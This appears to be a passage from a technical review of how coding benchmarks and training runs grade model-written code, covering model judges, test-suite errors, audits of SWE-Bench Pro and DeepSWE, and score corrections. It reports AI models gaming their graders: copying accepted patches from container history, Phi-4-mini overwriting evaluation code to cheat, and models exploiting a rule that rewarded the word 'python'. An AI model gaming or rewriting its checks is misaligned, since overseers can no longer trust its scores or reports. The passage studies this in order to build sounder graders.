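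The method depends partly on a reference, even though the judge didn't see the original video. Models wrote the criteria from the description used to create the original page, and Dai, Lai and colleagues then dropped any criterion that the original failed. For a task that starts from a written request, the builder would have to derive the criteria from the request alone.

In *WebCraftBench* (2026), automated scores for web applications agreed with human votes on 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3 percent. When the two scores in a pair clearly differed, agreement rose above 90 percent.

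Judges can agree about which page is better even if neither page works. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that pages visually similar to their targets handled only 20 to 52 percent of user interactions correctly.

### Combining a judge with tests

Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, combine a judge with tests and a comparison with the original code. Their system, built at Meta, reads a developer's conversation with a coding assistant and writes a specification of the program that came out of it. A second agent rebuilds the program from the specification without seeing the original code. The rebuilt program's score, out of 6, is

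$$3t + 2v + a$$

Here *t* is the share of tests passed and *v* the share of yes-or-no conditions met. For the last term, *a*, a judge sees the conversation and both versions of the program, and gives a 1 if it decides that the rebuilt one does what the developer wanted and a 0 otherwise. Paltenghi and Chandra gave this comparison the lowest weight so that the score wouldn't reward literal copies of the original. The tests also adapt to small differences such as a renamed function, so a new name needn't cause a failure the way it did in pylint-4551.

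In one case, a program rebuilt from the developer's summary passed neither of its two tests, met 3 of 12 conditions and failed the comparison, for a score of 0.5. The program rebuilt from the system's specification scored 6. Across 72 projects, the average score rose from 5.06 to 5.74 after the system revised its specifications.

The score works for comparing specifications, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a program passes. A program that fails every test can still get 3 points from the other two parts, the same score as a program that passes every test and fails everything else. The system also checks the tests and conditions on the original program before using them, so a bug in the original can become a requirement.

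### What a judge can notice

Tests check only the requirements that someone has turned into tests. In the Google study, the judge used the edited requirements to examine 504 patches that had passed the test for the bug, and rejected 219. About a quarter of the reasons it gave were that the patch didn't address the real cause, for example because it switched off the warning. Most of the others were that the patch broke a listed requirement, sometimes one about style or memory management. A company may want to reject such code, but a benchmark that measures correctness should score quality separately.

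A judge can also save reviewers time. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes one that screens generated patches before engineers see them. On a benchmark, it caught 72 unacceptable patches and rejected 11 acceptable ones, so 13 percent of its rejections were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable in code review, where engineers have fewer bad patches to read. In a training run, each wrong rejection would train the model to avoid an acceptable patch.

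Judges can also explain their verdicts. In Farrag's study of short programs, models correctly rejected faulty code and proposed a fix in 3,643 reviews, and 93.1 percent of the fixes passed the task's tests. Someone building a grader can test such a fix to check whether the judge found a real fault.

### Faults that reading misses

A judge that reads code without running it has to predict what the code will do. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the judge overlooked wrong behaviour in 37 percent of the false acceptances examined, such as a missing check that the task explicitly required. The judges also underrated code written by people. The paper suggests that such code may look less natural to a model than code written by models.

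It isn't clear how much judges favour models from their own family. In WebVR, Kimi K2.5 was the judge and also ranked first, though by less than a point. Guan and colleagues checked for this bias by scoring the same work with GPT-5.4, and found no sign that their Claude judge favoured the Claude model.

Recent models make fewer mistakes on short programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that judges without test results rejected much correct code, especially when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. By Farrag's calculation, they rejected an average of 60.7 percent with that prompt. Newer models rejected 20.3 percent of the same programs, and some of the programs they rejected had real defects. With corrected labels and some added Java programs, Farrag's judges rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs and accepted 1.0 percent of faulty ones when asked only for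 a verdict. Showing the judges each program's results on the task's own examples made no clear difference.

A judge that can run code may still not run the candidate. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, with GPT-6.2 Astra, use Python while it reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it ran only its own corrected version. It caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, a few of which may have had real faults. A builder can check each rejection by requiring the judge to supply an input on which the candidate fails, then running the candidate on that input.

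A judge may also give different verdicts on the same program. In *RXSynth*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on a second run in 94.6 percent of cases. Verdicts on borderline cases are less stable. When Farrag's judges re-graded programs that were labelled correct but that they had rejected, they accepted them 28 times out of 167. A majority vote over several runs would reduce errors that vary between runs, but not consistent ones.

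### Stronger solvers, weaker judges

A judge's error rate can depend on which agent wrote the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The judges saw the issue and the patch but no reference or test results. The stronger the agent, the more often they accepted patches that had failed the tests. The same pattern appeared with a second agent, OpenHands.

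If a judge accepts more of a new version's wrong patches than of the old version's, the new version can score higher without solving more tasks. Suppose both versions solve 60 percent of tasks, and the judge accepts 90 percent of correct patches from each. If it accepts 20 percent of the old version's wrong patches and 30 percent of the new version's, the judged scores are 62 and 66 percent. In Li's study, three judges each compared 20 pairs of versions. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's scores showed a clear improvement that the test results could not confirm.

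The stronger agents may have written wrong patches that looked more convincing. But more of their failed patches may also have been valid ones that over-specified tests rejected, in which case the judges were right to accept them. Li used the tests as the standard for correctness, and people have not yet reviewed the patches independently.

Correcting the new version's score using the judge's errors on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A builder who relies on a judge therefore needs checked examples from every version they compare.

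## Measuring the grader's errors and choosing a grader

The builder can use checked examples to measure the errors of any grader, whether a test suite or a model judge. They take candidates that the grader has passed or failed, check which are correct, and count the incorrect ones that passed separately from the correct ones that failed.

### Auditing passes as well as fails

1. Run the reference solution and the unchanged starting code through the grader. The reference should pass and the starting code should fail.
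2. Choose tasks at random, then choose passes and fails at random from every model on those tasks. It is better to have a few runs on many tasks than many runs on a few, because one faulty test affects every run on its task.
3. Have at least two people label each candidate as right, wrong or undecided without seeing the grader's verdict. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI similarly asked engineers to judge each task before they looked at the automated analysis.
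4. Scale the counts up to the full set of runs and calculate both error rates. Counting the undecided candidates first as right and then as wrong gives a range.

Labels are easier to get for contest problems, because the contest sites have the official tests. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, submitted model-written programs to a contest site and compared its verdicts with those of their own tests. Such comparisons can still take a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues ran programs more than 300 million times, on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores, to compare CodeContests+ with the original tests.

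Suppose that a grader passes 300 of 1,000 runs and fails 700, and that people label 100 of each. They find 10 wrong candidates among the passes and 20 right ones among the fails. Scaling up gives an estimated 30 false acceptances and 140 false rejections, so about 410 candidates are right and 590 are wrong.

| Error as a share of | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| All passes, or all fails | 10% | 20% |
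| All runs | 3% | 14% |
| All wrong candidates, or all right ones | 5% | 34% |

The last row gives the false-acceptance rate *a* and the false-rejection rate *b*. Here the grader rejects a third of all correct work. An audit that reports only "20 percent" is ambiguous.

Auditing only the fails would find the 140 false rejections and raise the score from 30 to 44 percent, but the true score is 41 percent. It also couldn't measure *b*, which depends on how many of the passes are right. The greater danger is that the builder responds by loosening the tests, which removes the false rejections but lets through wrong candidates that nobody looks for. A grader that passed every candidate would show no errors in such an audit, because there would be no fails to check.

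A model can do the labelling instead of people, but its mistakes will look like the grader's. If the model mislabels 5 percent of candidates, a perfect grader will appear to have a 5 percent error rate.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026 Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, published an audit of this kind along with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. The benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. Engineers, many of them maintainers of those projects, write the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from old pull requests, and write the tests by hand. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* explains that the reference solution is only for reviewers and isn't used in grading.

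These tests check what a user of the code can observe. For example, if a function has to run both ordinary and asynchronous callbacks, a test can check that it calls each one and waits for the asynchronous one to finish. The solver can name and arrange the internal functions in any way.

Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on them, three times each. A language model then judged whether each patch did what the task asked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the error figures, and Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) gives the number of runs.

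| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Runs judged | 789 | 735 |
| Tests passed a patch that the judge called wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests failed a patch that the judge called right | 24.0% | 1.1% |

The two error figures, 8.5 percent for wrong patches that passed the tests and 24 percent for correct patches that failed, are almost certainly shares of all runs. Both articles describe the 24 percent as a share of correct patches, but they also say that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all runs, which is the sum of the two figures. If 8.5 percent of wrong patches had passed and 24 percent of correct ones had failed, the overall error rate would be between those two numbers.

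Another figure from the audit has a similar problem. SWE-Bench Pro's containers included the project's later history, and some models copied the accepted patch from it. VentureBeat reports that copying accounted for about 25 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's passes and 18 percent of Opus 4.7's. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a conference talk by a Datacurve engineer, gives the same two percentages for how often the models tried to copy the patch.

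### How far to trust the audit

Some of the rejections are clearly unfair. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent wrote the required logic inline and failed, as in pylint-4551, because the tests imported a helper function that only the accepted patch had.

The overall rates are less certain, because they measure disagreement between the tests and a model judge. Datacurve's own technical report describes them that way, according to the write-up of Shi's talk. A judge that too readily accepts incorrect patches would inflate the number of false rejections. But the same judge disagreed with the tests on only 1.4 percent of DeepSWE runs, so it probably made few random mistakes there. SWE-Bench Pro's patches may have been harder to judge.

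The number of tasks is a bigger limitation than the number of runs. In the extreme case where every run on a faulty task is a false rejection, 24 percent of runs corresponds to about 7 of the 30 tasks, and the true share of faulty tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 41 percent. Some runs are also missing, since thirty tasks, ten configurations and three attempts should give 900 runs per benchmark. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's leaderboard leaves out runs with provider or infrastructure errors, which may explain part of the shortfall if the audit did the same.

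Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result, and VentureBeat says that others need to reproduce it. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, made a start by running all 113 reference solutions through DeepSWE's tests, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. Every solution failed at first, which Kim traced to a piece of software missing from the test machine. Once it was installed, four solutions still failed, even when Kim reran each one alone. The cause could be a faulty task, an unstable test or a change in software that the project depends on.

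Kim's result is compatible with Datacurve's low error rates, because a random sample of 30 would miss all four of these tasks 29 percent of the time. In June, Datacurve released a new version that fixed changed dependencies and removed unstable tests from some tasks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the top models kept the same order, but the score of one Gemini 3.5 Flash configuration rose from 28 to 37 percent.

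### Correcting a score

If the error rates are known, a builder can estimate how many candidates were really right. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are right and *q* the share that pass. The passes consist of right candidates that the grader accepts and wrong ones that it fails to catch:

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

If two models have the same error rates, the formula also shows what happens to the gap between them:

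$$q_1 - q_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(1-a-b)$$

The two readings of Datacurve's figures give different corrections. Suppose half of the runs pass. If 8.5 and 24 percent are the rates *a* and *b*, then *p* is 0.415/0.675, or about 61 percent. If they are shares of all runs, the builder subtracts the false acceptances from the passes and adds the false rejections, which gives 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5 percent. In that case, the tests would have rejected about 37 percent of the right patches (24/65.5) and accepted about 25 percent of the wrong ones (8.5/34.5).

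| Meaning of 8.5% and 24% | *a* | *b* | Really right, if half pass | How a true gap of 20 points would look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of wrong and of right patches | 8.5% | 24% | 61% | 13.5 points |
| Shares of all runs | 24.6% | 36.6% | 65.5% | 7.7 points |

Errors this large can make models of very different ability look similar. VentureBeat reports that the scores of the models Datacurve tested span about 30 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. Multiplying 70 by the factor in the last row, about 0.39, gives 27, which is close to the span on SWE-Bench Pro. But the grader's errors may explain only part of the difference, because the tasks also differ. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

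The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Dividing by 0.39 turns a 3-point margin of error in the observed score into nearly 8 points, before allowing for uncertainty in *a* and *b*. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the score contains no information about correctness, so it can't be corrected.

### Why one correction cannot repair a ranking

As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, a higher observed score gives a higher corrected score, so applying the same correction to every model changes the scores but not their order.

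The grader can rank models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose that model A writes right patches for 60 percent of tasks and model B for 55 percent. The grader accepts 8.5 percent of wrong patches from both. It rejects 24 percent of A's right patches but only 10 percent of B's, perhaps because B reproduces function names memorized from the accepted patches. A then scores 49 percent and B scores 53 percent. Correcting both scores with the same error rates, 8.5 and 24 percent, gives 60 percent for A and 66 percent for B, which widens B's lead.

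In He and colleagues' data, tests made by the CodeContests method rejected 34 percent of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct programs on medium-difficulty problems, compared with 16 percent of GPT-4o's. The two models solved different problems, which may explain some of the difference.

The share of passing programs that are wrong varies even more, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs for the tests to miss. On the hardest problems, 82 percent of the Qwen programs that passed the tests in TACO, another contest dataset, were wrong, compared with 37 percent for GPT-4o.

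To correct a ranking for the grader's errors, the builder needs separate error rates for each model. In Li's study of model judges, reusing the error rates from one agent version for the next made the comparison much worse. Estimating a false-rejection rate of about 24 percent to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 280 independent correct patches, but Datacurve's audit had at most 90 runs per model. Fixing the faulty tasks and regrading every model is often less work.

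### Training with a faulty grader

Most experiments on this question use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each task the model writes a group of programs, the grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the programs with above-average rewards more likely. If all the programs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. The thousands of CodeContests problems whose tests reject nearly every correct program are therefore close to useless for training.

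Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random grading errors should affect training. On average, a right program earns 1 − *a* − *b* more reward than a wrong one, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two scores. The model improves when this factor is positive, but more slowly as it gets smaller. At 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps as with a grader that makes no errors. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

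In this theory, a model trained for long enough ends up equally good with any grader whose factor is positive, but real training runs stop earlier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports Rad and colleagues' experiments on code. A model trained with a clean grader scored 20.8. With the factor lowered to 0.3, the score fell to 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false rejections and to 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

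Random grading errors can be fairly common without doing much harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of programs. Reversing 20 percent of groups lowered the score by less than one point on average, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by about two, though the true losses could be a few points larger. At 40 percent, the score dropped sharply. Reversing the results of individual programs did more damage. At a rate of 10 percent, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

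Random errors like these are different each time the model sees a task, so they partly cancel out. A weak test suite makes the same mistake every time, and a model may learn to rely on that mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a 2026 study of arithmetic tasks, added rules that wrongly rewarded certain answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule triggered by the word "python" lowered the share of correct answers from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. The study found that training was much slower but didn't collapse when the rule worked only 80 percent of the time, and that the model no longer exploited the rule when it worked 50 percent of the time.

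Some repeated mistakes are harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding them with either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred extra ones. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, but the two versions of the main model scored only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training. Unlike a magic word, the tests' weaknesses differed from task to task, and the models seemed to keep making mistakes they already made before training.

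Zhang also checked the 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed faults in only 48 percent of them. The extra tests may have failed many of the others unfairly.

Two experiments compared whole test suites for contest problems by training models with them. Wang et al. trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems twice, once with the original CodeContests tests and once with their own. Using their own tests instead of the originals raised its score on new problems from 95.8 to 96.5 percent for easy ones, 78.6 to 81.2 for medium ones and 32.9 to 34.0 for hard ones. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, which started at 38.5 percent. Training with TACO's tests lowered its score to 37.0 percent, while training with their own tests raised it to 39.4.

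These differences are small, and He and colleagues measured theirs on only 105 problems. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on examples of its own work. Training on examples that had failed the tests led to a higher score than training on a random mix of passes and fails (34.0 versus 32.8 percent), so a gap of one or two points on this benchmark may mean little. The improved suites also reduced both kinds of error together, so neither experiment can show which kind did more harm.

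Overall, the evidence suggests that false acceptances are more dangerous in training than false rejections, especially if the model can trigger them easily on many tasks. The worst case is a grader that the model can change. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the evaluation code. It cheated in 99.9 percent of its attempts and actually solved 1.2 percent of the problems. DeepSWE v1.1 guards against this by copying only the submitted patch into a fresh container and running the tests there.

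False rejections do harm too, because they slow learning. If they follow a pattern, the model may also learn a pointless way to avoid them. For example, one model learned to answer in Chinese because its grader rejected answers in English.

It isn't clear how well all this applies to large coding agents. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and none studied grader errors in long agent tasks.

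A builder can look for weak tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the problem. They also recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, because the model's programs change as it learns.

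### What each method costs

Methods that need little writing at the start tend to need more checking later. The figures below for writing and checking come from different projects, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Method | What someone has to write | Labour and computing | Likely bias | What can go untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference program | A correct program, preconditions and an input generator | Little labour per task, but up to hundreds of runs per candidate | Rejects other valid answers and accepts the reference's bugs | Rare inputs |
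| Checker | A program that validates answers, and an input generator | $0.23 per problem for model-written inputs and checkers (He and colleagues), plus review | Rejects unusual valid answers if the author thought only of the usual one | Rare inputs |
| Tests from an accepted patch | Nothing at first | About 33 minutes of engineers' time per task to repair SWE-Bench Pro | Favours the original design and models that remember it | Parts of the request that the original author didn't test |
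| Extra tests based on an accepted patch | Tests, usually by a model | About $2.50 per task for SWE-ABS, plus review by hand | Rejects more valid alternatives | Faults that the test writer didn't imagine |
| Hand-written tests of behaviour | A clear list of rules and tests for each | Time from someone who knows the project, then cheap runs | Follows the author's reading of unclear rules | Combinations of rules |
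| Properties and metamorphic relations | True statements about all outputs, and an input generator | Some expert thought, then many cheap runs | Accepts wrong programs if a property is missing | Anything that no property mentions |
| Proof | A formal specification, and a proof from the solver | About 40 minutes per short function to write and review the specification | Rejects right programs without a proof | Speed, and anything the specification leaves out |
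| Agreement between generated programs | Nothing | $8.81 for ten GPT-4o programs per task on MBPP | Accepts shared mistakes and rejects rare right answers | Inputs on which every program makes the same mistake |
| Model judge | Instructions and criteria | At least one model call per candidate | Accepts plausible wrong code, sometimes more often from strong models | Whatever the judge doesn't notice or run |

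Model-written tests are easy to produce, but they need checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9 percent of the tests a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### With a trusted program, an accepted patch or only a text

If a trusted program exists, differential testing is usually the best choice, after you check the program against a few independently written solutions. Inputs with several right answers also need a checker that accepts any of them, unless the task is to reproduce the program's behavior and the solver can run it.

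If there is only an accepted patch, the builder can start from the patch's tests and change either the tests or the task statement until the two agree. If that isn't possible, it is better to drop the task. Next, the builder should add the project's full test suite, which already exists. Extra tests come last, because each one has to be tried on several different valid solutions.

If there is only a written specification, it is best to grade with tests or properties for each of its rules, using expected answers that a person has checked. Generated programs are more useful for finding inputs where the specification is unclear, because the programs disagree on them, than for passing or failing a candidate. A proof is worth the effort for short, critical functions whose rules are easy to state in logic. For requirements that no test can capture, such as whether a web page looks right, a model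 judge with a list of criteria may be the only practical option, and people should regularly check samples of both its passes and its fails.
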